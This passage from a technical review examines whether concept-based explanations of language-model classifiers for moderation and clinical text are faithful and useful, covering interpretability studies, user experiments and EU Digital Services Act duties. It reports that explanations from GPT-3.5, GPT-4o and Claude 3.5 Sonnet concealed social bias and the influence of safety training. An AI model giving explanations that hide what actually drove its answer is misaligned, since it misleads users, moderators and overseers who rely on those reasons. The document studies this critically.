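D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For gender in the nurse question, it is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

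The second quantity is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, averaged over the original and edited questions. For gender this is 0. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the correlation between the two quantities across its concepts. Suppose that age and traits have effects of only 0.05 and 0.10, and the explanations mention them 67% and 84% of the time. The correlation is then −0.95, because the explanations leave out gender, the concept that matters most.

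A correlation does not measure the size of the effects, so a model that barely responds to any concept can still score highly. It is also unstable when there are few concepts, and with only two it must be 1, −1 or undefined. The researchers therefore make the estimates for all the questions in a data set together. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as demographic details, have effects of similar size, and that explanations are about equally faithful from one question to the next. This makes the estimates more stable but pulls the estimate for an unusual question towards the average, which is a drawback for a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

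A second language model lists the concepts, edits the questions and judges what each explanation implies. The method assumes that one concept can be changed without changing the others. This assumption is reasonable for a candidate's age and gender, but harder to justify for "uses a slur" and "a member of the group would feel attacked".

The experiments covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. On questions designed to expose social bias, the method found explanations that concealed the bias, as earlier work had. It also found that explanations from all three models left out the influence of safety measures, which was a new pattern. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

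The result about safety measures suggests a risk for moderation. Developers train language models to be careful about certain groups and topics, so a model might answer yes to "is this insulting?" partly because the comment names such a group, and then justify the answer by quoting the comment's wording.

### Erasing a concept inside the model

Some experiments edit a text and check whether the model's answer changes. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) object in *NeuroFaith* that such experiments never examine the model's computation, and that the model may base its new answer on some other part of the edited text. Their method takes the concepts named in a model's explanation and uses the model's internal states to test whether each one affected the prediction.

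The researchers applied the method to classifying news stories (AG News) and legal provisions (Ledgar). The model first predicts a label and then explains its choice in prose. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, identifies which concepts from a fixed list the explanation mentions. The researchers already have texts annotated for the concepts on this list.

The program then computes a direction c for each concept in each layer, as CT-CBM does, from the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. To erase the concept, it subtracts this direction from h, the activation at the last token, while the model is processing the text:

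h ← h − λc, with λ between 0 and 1

It does so in every layer where a simple probe detects the concept with an F1 above 60%. It records the probability of the originally predicted label for different values of λ and fits the line p = β₀ + β₁λ. The slope β₁ is the concept's importance, which counts as zero unless it passes a significance test at the 1% level. Faithfulness is the share of mentioned concepts with positive importance, so an explanation that mentions four concepts, three of them with positive importance, scores 75%.

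The published formula seems to have the wrong sign. If erasing "currency" lowers the probability of "business" from 0.90 to 0.60, the concept supports the label, but the slope is −0.30. As written, the rule would count only concepts whose removal makes the label more likely. The researchers may have reversed the sign in their program but not in the formula.

These are the average faithfulness scores, with separate figures for texts that the model classified correctly and incorrectly:

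| Model | AG News, correct | AG News, incorrect | Ledgar, correct | Ledgar, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Explanations of correct predictions scored higher in six of the eight comparisons. Larger models didn't consistently score higher, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored below the 9-billion one in every column. A common fault was to cite business concepts for a story that the model had classified as world news, or the reverse.

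NeuroFaith scores only the concepts that an explanation mentions, so it can detect false claims but not omissions. If GPT-3.5's explanation had named only "skills", and skills had a small but significant effect, it would have scored 100% even though gender mattered much more. Matton and colleagues' correlation is sensitive to both false claims and omissions, if the omitted concept is on the list.

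### How erasure can mislead

Suppose a moderation model's activation consists of two numbers, one for how insulting a comment is and one for whether it mentions food. The logit for "hateful" is twice the first number. A probe could detect "mentions food" perfectly from the activation, even though the second number has no effect on the prediction.

Now suppose that comments about food tend to be polite. On average, their insult number is 0.5 lower than that of other comments and their food number is 1 higher, so the direction for "mentions food" is (−0.5, 1). Subtracting it raises the insult number by 0.5 and the logit by 1. A comment with a probability of 0.50 would rise to 0.73. The experiment would appear to show that mentioning food had counted against the label "hateful", although the probability rose because the erasure changed the information about insults.

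Concepts in news stories and sensitive comments are often correlated in this way. NeuroFaith also subtracts the same vector from every text, however strongly the concept is present. A change in one layer carries over to the next, where the program may subtract again. Bhan and colleagues limit λ to 1 because stronger interventions can make the model collapse. A score of 96% would be more convincing if erasing concepts the explanation did not mention, using vectors of the same length, usually left the prediction unchanged. If those erasures changed the prediction just as often, the score would mainly show that the model is easy to disturb.

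A direction that researchers can read may also have no influence on the classifier's decision. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* that later layers of a classifier can discard directions that don't help with the decision. Such a direction would still be easy to find in the earlier layer.

Another NeuroFaith experiment shows that a concept's presence in a model's activations can be only loosely related to whether the model answers correctly. To name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, for example, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. Bhan and colleagues used a tool that translates activations into words to check whether the intermediate name appeared. The right name appeared in 48% to 65% of cases when the four models answered such questions correctly, and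 in 44% to 47% when the Gemma models answered incorrectly.

A model may link *Persona* to Sweden without using the director, or the tool may have missed his name. The model may also identify the director and then get his country wrong. Finding "Bergman" in the activations therefore doesn't show that the answer depended on him. But in this experiment, NeuroFaith counts an explanation as faithful whenever the tool finds the name that the explanation gives, a much weaker requirement than the erasure test for news stories.

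The researchers also trained probes to recognise unfaithful explanations from the activations, with F1 scores between 61% and 75%. On the questions with an intermediate step, pushing the activations in the "faithful" direction turned 8% to 11% of unfaithful explanations into faithful ones. But they measured this rate with the same detection tool, so it shows only that the explanation and the detected name agreed more often, not that the name had begun to influence the model's answer.

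### Risk factors in suicide-ideation classifiers

Several studies from 2026 look for named concepts in models that classify sensitive text. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026) examined two versions of ALBERT, a small text classifier. They trained one on Reddit posts from users with different levels of suicide risk, and the other on 30% of those posts plus posts ChatGPT wrote to cover neglected risk factors, such as immigration and family problems.

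To find concepts inside each classifier, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large set. For an activation x, the strength of feature i and the reconstruction of x are

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Here, the autoencoder had 4,096 features for activations of 768 numbers.

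For each risk factor, the researchers averaged the feature strengths separately over posts about it and over unrelated Reddit posts. They then measured the cosine distance between the two averages, which is 0 if they point in the same direction. The table shows the distances for six of the 13 risk factors.

| Risk factor | Classifier trained on Reddit posts | Classifier with ChatGPT posts added |
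|---|---|---|
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Financial crisis | 0.213 | 0.524 |
| Anxiety | 0.049 | 0.268 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |

The distance rose for 11 of the 13. Ghanadian and colleagues conclude that the added posts gave the classifier clearer representations of risk factors that had been rare in its training data.

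The comparison is seriously confounded because the posts about risk factors were synthetic and related to suicide, while the baseline posts were neither. A classifier trained on ChatGPT's writing could separate the two sets by style, or by a general sense of distress, without representing immigration at all. Comparing synthetic posts about immigration with synthetic posts about other risk factors would remove both explanations.

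The researchers also assigned each feature to the risk factor for which its average strength was highest. A feature that averaged 0.11 for "bullying" and 0.10 for every other factor would therefore be assigned to "bullying". They acknowledge that a feature may respond to several topics.

Even with a better baseline, the study would show only that a concept is present, because the distance compares activations with one another without using the classifier's prediction. Ghanadian and colleagues acknowledge this and propose fixing or amplifying features in future work to see whether the prediction changes. Until someone runs that test, a clinician can't infer from the value of 0.903 for unemployment that the classifier relies on job loss.

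### Symptom directions for depression

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, looked for symptoms in Gemma 3 27B, a general language model that they did not train for the task. They took 51 excerpts from six sources, including diagnostic manuals and questionnaires, and grouped them into mood, somatic (bodily) symptoms and suicidality. For each group, they averaged the activations in layer 21, where the groups were furthest apart. They then expressed other texts as a weighted sum of the three averages:

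activation ≈ β_mood v_mood + β_somatic v_somatic + β_suicidality v_suicidality

To test this, they used 423 passages from a memoir of depression, a handbook and Reddit, with 141 for each group of symptoms. The table gives the median coefficients.

| Experts' label | Mood coefficient | Somatic coefficient | Suicidality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Somatic | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
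| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

Zhu and colleagues read the table column by column. The mood passages have the highest mood coefficient of the three groups, and the same holds for the other two symptoms. They take this as agreement with the experts who labelled the passages.

A clinician with one patient would read the table row by row, and every row has its highest value under suicidality, so the typical passage about low mood would look like a passage about suicide. The coefficients can rank passages on one symptom but can't show which symptom is most prominent in a passage.

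The likely cause is that the three averages are almost parallel. For example, if two symptom vectors were (1, 0) and (1, 0.02), a text at (1, 0.02) would have coefficients of 0 and 1, while a text at (1, 0.04) would have −1 and 2. A change of only 0.02 in the activation changes each coefficient by 1. Gemma's vectors are about as close to parallel as this pair, judging by their reported condition number of 14,612, compared with about 10,000 for the pair.

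The three medians in each row also add up to about 1, which we would expect if all the texts share a large common component, like the 1 in (1, 0.02) and (1, 0.04). The coefficients would then behave like shares of a fixed total. A patient with severe symptoms of all three kinds couldn't score high on all of them, so the scores wouldn't serve their purpose of tracking each symptom's severity.

The passages' sources may explain some of the differences between groups. The mood passages all came from the two books, whereas 62% of the somatic passages and 75% of the suicidality passages came from Reddit. The researchers had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every text in the third person to reduce differences in style, but some may remain.

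They also built a single depression direction by subtracting the average for positive texts from the average for depressive ones. It scored a depressive passage higher than a description of a happy moment 78.9% of the time. The happy moment with the highest depression score was "Their sore throat cleared up". The researchers say the score isn't reliable for individual texts.

These results concern only whether the symptoms are present in Gemma's activations. Gemma was not predicting depression, so no prediction could have used them. A classifier trained on the same activations might rely on the suicidality direction, the writer's vocabulary, or both.

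### Removing artefacts from clinical predictions

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, intervene in a prediction. Their system, CAST, reads discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and estimates whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. A model can learn to rely on what the researchers call artefacts, which are templates, separators and other features of how a hospital writes its notes. Predictions based on them might fail at another hospital.

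They trained sparse autoencoders on a clinical text model and showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the ten contexts that activated each feature most strongly. Gemini described the feature, gave it a category and judged whether it was related to mortality. If three separate runs all called a feature an artefact unrelated to mortality, CAST removed it:

h̃ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ, summed over the artefact features

Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j and dⱼ is its direction. Unlike in NeuroFaith, the amount removed depends on how active the feature is in the text. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in place. The researchers then trained the layers above this point to predict without the artefacts.

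The evidence that CAST improves predictions is uneven. It significantly improved AUC in four of eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. It never significantly improved the area under the precision–recall curve, which is more informative when an outcome is as rare as this one (under 4% of patients). With one version of ClinicalBERT, CAST raised AUC from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the artefacts from the notes gave 0.855, though deletion lowered AUC in the three other settings. The MIMIC notes all come from one hospital, so the experiments don't test whether CAST transfers better to other hospitals.

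The researchers also compared removing artefact features with removing the same number of mortality-related features. Removing the artefact features improved the predictions, while removing the mortality-related features made them worse, so the two sets carry different information. The result is weaker evidence that an ordinary model uses the artefacts, because the upper layers had learned to work without the removed features. To show that, one would remove the artefact features from a finished, ordinary classifier and count how many predictions changed.

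CAST's audit of individual predictions gives better evidence of use. For each feature, the program estimates how much the logit would fall if the feature were removed from the finished model:

Aⱼ = Σ zₜⱼ (∇ₜs · dⱼ), summed over the tokens t

where s is the logit and ∇ₜs is its rate of change as the activation at token t changes. Mu and Chen checked the estimates by actually removing about 180 features one at a time from each of 30 documents. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.976, so the estimates identify the influential features well. The sizes were less accurate, with an average relative error of 0.38.

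The prediction therefore uses these features, but their names come from Gemini. "Palliative care" and "COPD exacerbation" (a worsening of chronic lung disease) raised the estimated risk, and "independent ambulation" (walking unaided) lowered it, all of which makes medical sense. However, "discharge mentions" was also among the features that lowered the estimate most, and in a collection of discharge summaries it could easily be an artefact. Only 44% to 51% of the features that at least one run called artefacts met the strict rule for removal, so such cases are likely.

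Gemini's three runs agreed fairly well (kappa 0.71 to 0.81), but runs of one model on the same ten contexts can agree on a wrong name. Gemini classified 71% to 80% of all features as related to mortality, although the autoencoders had learned them before anyone trained the model to predict deaths. Gemini was told in its prompt that the model predicts mortality, which may have led it to classify more features as related.

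The prompt also required five medical search terms for every feature. If a feature detected only formatting, Gemini had to take the terms from whatever medical context was visible. The program uses these terms to look up diagnosis codes, so a feature that responds to line breaks could end up with the code for a disease mentioned nearby. Mu and Chen call for clinicians to check the labels, and they acknowledge that an artefact may carry valid information. For example, doctors may write longer lists for sicker patients.

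### Influential concepts and coherent concepts

The concepts that most influence a classifier may not be the easiest for people to name. Le Bail and colleagues compared five methods for extracting concepts from classifiers, using seven language models and four tasks, including detecting offensive tweets. Independent component analysis (ICA) separates the activations into statistically independent parts. ConceptSHAP searches for directions that preserve the classifier's predictions. HI-Concept also favours concepts whose removal changes the predictions. The other two are an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ClassifSAE, the researchers' own version. ClassifSAE is trained to reproduce the classifier's labels from a small set of features, with a penalty on features that are active on too many texts.

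Each method extracted 20 concepts. The researchers replaced the classifier's activation with a reconstruction from those concepts and checked how often the prediction stayed the same. They then removed one concept at a time and counted how often the label changed on texts where the concept had been active. To measure coherence, they used a separate network to compare the meanings of all the texts that activated each concept. The table shows the published results averaged over the seven models.

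| Method | Predictions preserved | Labels changed by removing one concept | Coherence | Texts on which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98% | 3% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 95% | 3% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99% | 21% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 95% | 7% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 97% | 13% | 0.41 | 9% |

HI-Concept finds the most influential concepts overall, but they are less coherent than those from three of the other methods. ClassifSAE's concepts are the most coherent and the second most influential. The influence ranking depends on the classifier. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, removing a ClassifSAE concept changed 17.6% of labels, compared with 7.3% for HI-Concept.

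Concepts can preserve a model's predictions without explaining them. ICA's 20 concepts together preserve 98% of the predictions, but removing any one concept rarely matters, and the texts that activate it have little in common. A person given a list of these concepts would learn almost nothing about a decision.

The label changes are evidence that the classifier uses the concepts, because the altered activation passes through the rest of the real classifier. But the researchers took the concepts from near the end of each network, where the label may already be determined. A concept active on half of all texts, the average for HI-Concept, may represent little more than the label. ClassifSAE's low activation rate makes this less likely, and its published examples include separate concepts for technology companies and for cybersecurity and spam within one news category.

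The coherence measure favours concepts that describe topics. Tweets about a football club have similar meanings, so a "football" concept would score well. Sarcastic tweets may be about anything, so a feature that detected sarcasm perfectly might score badly. The most coherent concepts may therefore not be the most useful for classifying offensive language, where tone and intention often matter more than topic.

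### When a reasoning model scores the concepts

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer who uses one to score "insult" gets a detailed argument along with each yes or no. The experiments above can't show how faithful that argument is in today's frontier models, because Matton and colleagues tested much older models and Bhan and colleagues tested small ones that explained their answers afterwards. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it but still omit other influences, as GPT-3.5's explanations omitted gender. Scores also fell from the 9-billion to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, so developers shouldn't assume that a more capable model will be more faithful. An unfaithful argument doesn't change how a strict bottleneck uses the yes or no, but it can mislead a moderator who reads it. Developers can check the model they use by swapping the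 group named in several hundred comments. If the answer changes for, say, 12% of them and the reasoning never mentions the group, the site shouldn't present that reasoning to users as the explanation for the score.

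## Whether concept explanations help the people who use them

After checking how faithful its explanations are, a site still has to find out whether they help moderators make better decisions. One way is to show some people only the model's label, show others the label and the concepts, and compare how often each group is right.

### Six concepts beside an email or a bird

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran this comparison with 705 members of the public. In one task, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

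Each person judged ten items, two of which the model had labelled wrongly. One group saw nothing from the model, a second saw its label, and a third saw its label and its six concepts, shown as boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. For emails, the concepts included "time pressure", "attachment interaction" and "reply request". A fourth group could also click a box to switch the concept on or off and see whether the label changed. The table shows how often people were right.

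| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people who saw concepts did better than people who had no support. But overall, they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the label.

Concept explanations did help people with the emails that the model got wrong, which is where reviewers need help most. People who saw fixed concepts classified 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The difference was only just statistically significant.

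In the bird task, people who could change concepts did better than those given just the label only after Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 (of 86) who never changed any. The rest were right 86% of the time. With this exclusion, the groups compared are no longer randomly assigned, and people who chose to change concepts may also have looked harder at the photographs. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, since the same exclusion made no difference for emails. But extra effort might help more with unfamiliar birds than with familiar kinds of email.

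People left most wrong scores alone. On emails they changed 22% of the wrong scores and 9% of the right ones, and on birds they changed 33% and 5%. They were no more accurate on emails where they had changed a score (82%) than on the others (83%). On birds they were more accurate where they had changed a score (88% against 79%), though again they chose when to intervene.

The email concepts were hard to correct because people could reasonably disagree about them. When two of the researchers annotated the study's items independently, they agreed on 74% of the email concepts and 90% of the bird concepts. The model was also bad at detecting some of the email concepts. In 1,000 test emails, it found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply, yet its labels were about 92% accurate.

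The boxes also left out part of the calculation. The label predictor received soft scores from −1 to 1, but the "time pressure" box was the same blue at 0.1 as at 0.9, so two emails with identical boxes could get different labels. The researchers told participants this. The concepts helped with misclassified emails even though the display didn't show exactly how the predictor used the scores.

### How many concepts people can use

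Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts, partly because of an earlier study by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022). *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* had 125 crowd workers look at photographs of scenes. Some ticked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32, and a program used the ticks to score four possible scene types. Others saw example images instead of concepts. Everyone then said which of the four types they thought the model had predicted.

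| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the highest-scoring scene type matched the model's prediction. The researchers chose images for which correct ticks would always lead to the right answer, so the errors came from people misjudging the concepts. Longer lists took more time and made people miss more, without making the model easier to predict.

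After seeing the accuracy at each explanation length, most workers (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32. The workers were judging photographs, so the limit may differ for text, where a reader has to keep a whole comment or clinical note in mind.

CB-LLM has between 208 and 476 concepts, depending on the data set. Checking all of them would take 5 to 11 minutes per text at the 32-concept group's pace of about 1.4 seconds per concept. The explanations that Sun and colleagues showed to crowd raters list only five concepts, which a moderator can read quickly. But the moderator can't tell from these five whether the other 200 or more together mattered more. Adding the total contribution of the unlisted concepts would make this clear.

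### Clinicians and professional moderators

Doctors know far more about diagnosing skin conditions than the public knows about sparrows, so they might make better corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images of skin conditions. The doctors had help from a bottleneck with 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", that was right about seven of the ten images. The seven doctors who changed concept scores diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the other five.

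In Furby and colleagues' study, participants' changes often made the concept scores more accurate but generally didn't improve the model's diagnosis. In Koh and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values made its predictions much better. Furby and colleagues suggest that their model weighted the concepts differently from the doctors. Their study had only twelve participants, too few to rule out a real benefit, and no comparison group working without the model. Clinicians may have more influence when they revise the list of concepts, as HACHI's team did, than when they correct the scores for one patient.

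The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 65.6% of the images whose scores they changed and 81.8% of the others. The researchers infer that changing scores helped the doctors trust the model about as much as it deserved. But the disagreement may have come first, because a doctor who already disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to change the scores.

The best study of moderators, *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), measured how quickly 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. They saw a third of the posts on their own, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with the relevant words marked and labelled, for example as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison".

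Showing moderators the policy rule had no effect on their speed. Showing them the marked words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time, and 84% of the moderators preferred this. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on posts where the researchers deliberately gave a wrong explanation. The moderators were experienced and knew the policy well, which may have kept the wrong explanations from misleading them.

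These explanations resemble concepts, but they came from human annotators, so the study tests good explanations in a good format rather than the output of a bottleneck. The result suggests that a score for "dehumanises a group" may save little time unless the interface also shows which words it refers to. The snippets that GPT-4 copies in a Text Bottleneck Model could do this if they support the score.

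### What a platform has to tell the user

The person who wrote the post also needs reasons. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, a hosting service must send users a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts their content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool for users to understand and potentially challenge the decision. Online platforms also submit these statements to a public database run by the Commission. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) examines the database's strengths and limits.

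The text of the law, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers the facts and the use of automation. *Statement of reasons*, a summary by the software vendor Logora, also lists the rule applied and the ways to seek redress. A concept explanation could supply some of this information.

| What the statement must include | What a concept explanation could supply |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Nothing |
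| The facts and circumstances relied on | The concepts found in the post, preferably with the words that show them |
| The law or the clause of the site's terms that the post breaks | A match between the concepts and the parts of the rule |
| Whether the site used automated means to detect the post or decide about it | Nothing, since this depends on the site's procedure |
| The user's options for redress | Nothing |

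A list of scores would probably not be specific enough. *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a complaint by the German civil-rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, argues that the reasons must be as detailed as is reasonably possible and let users make effective use of their legal remedies. The group is arguing its own case, but its reading follows the purpose of the statement of reasons. A user who is told "Insult: 0.7" has much less to dispute than one who is shown the sentence that the site considers insulting.

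Suppose a site writes: "We removed your comment because it calls immigrants parasites, which breaks our rule against dehumanising speech. An automated system detected the comment, and a moderator decided to remove it." If the site also listed the user's options for redress, this statement could meet the duty without mentioning weights, activations or even concepts. The law requires the site to disclose that it used automation, but the provision on automated means doesn't require it to explain how the system turned the comment into a score. The statement would be true even if the classifier had reacted to the writer's dialect, because the moderator relied on the word "parasites".

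It is less clear what the site can write if no moderator was involved. The facts "relied on" could then mean either the facts that justify the removal or the features of the text that led the system to remove it. Under the second reading, the site would need evidence that its explanation was faithful before naming "parasites" as the reason.

### Usefulness against faithfulness

An explanation that is only partly faithful to the model can still help a user contest a decision, because the appeal depends on whether the stated concept is true of the comment and relevant to the rule. If the site alleges a threat and the comment contains none, the user can point this out and a reviewer can check. If the comment does contain a threat that breaks the rule, the site was right to remove it, even if the model responded to something else.

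The moderator and email studies both support this position. In the moderator study, explanations saved time even though they didn't describe any model's computation and so couldn't be faithful to one. In the email study, boxes that hid the strength of each score helped people resist the model's mistakes.

However, a convincing explanation can stop a reviewer from looking for the real reason for a classification. Explanations for wrong answers misled the readers in Wang and colleagues' survey and the clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment.

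A more recent experiment found a similar risk when people report illegal posts. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report posts and choose the legal provision that each one broke. One assistant highlighted a single provision and gave a reason for it. Another listed arguments for and against several provisions and highlighted none. When the researchers made the assistants favour a wrong provision, 46% of people chose correctly with the single suggestion and 74% with the arguments on both sides. When the assistants were right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, not a significant difference, but people took longer with the two-sided version (a median of 236 seconds against 204).

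The two-sided assistant both added counterarguments and removed the recommendation, so either change could explain the gain. The format is still promising for concept explanations. A moderator could see "uses a slur" as a reason to remove a comment and "quotes someone else's words" as a reason to keep it, with neither choice preselected.

All three experiments tested persuasive support for wrong answers, which isn't quite the same as testing unfaithful explanations. A faithful explanation can also mislead if the model mistakes a joke for a threat. A direct test of unfaithful explanations would use a classifier known to react to group names, and show some reviewers "mentions this group" as the reason for each removal and others "insult". If the reviewers who saw "insult" overturned fewer wrong removals, the difference would measure the harm done by the unfaithful reason.

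The best argument for faithfulness is that explanations can be true of each post and still hide a classifier's bias between groups. Suppose two dialect groups each post 1,000 equally mild insults, all of which break the rules. The classifier flags 300 from one group and 100 from the other because it reacts to dialect. All 400 statements of reasons correctly cite an insult. Every appeal fails, and nobody learns that one group is three times as likely to lose a post. The public database wouldn't reveal this by itself, because a site issues statements only for posts it restricts, and the comparison also requires the insults that stayed up.

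A reason that is true of the text is usually enough to decide a single appeal if a reviewer checks the post and looks for grounds to keep it. It isn't enough to decide whether the classifier is fair or should stay in use. A site's wording can reflect this difference. A moderator can verify "This comment calls immigrants parasites" by reading the comment, but "our system removed this comment because it calls immigrants parasites" is a claim about the model and needs evidence from tests of the model.
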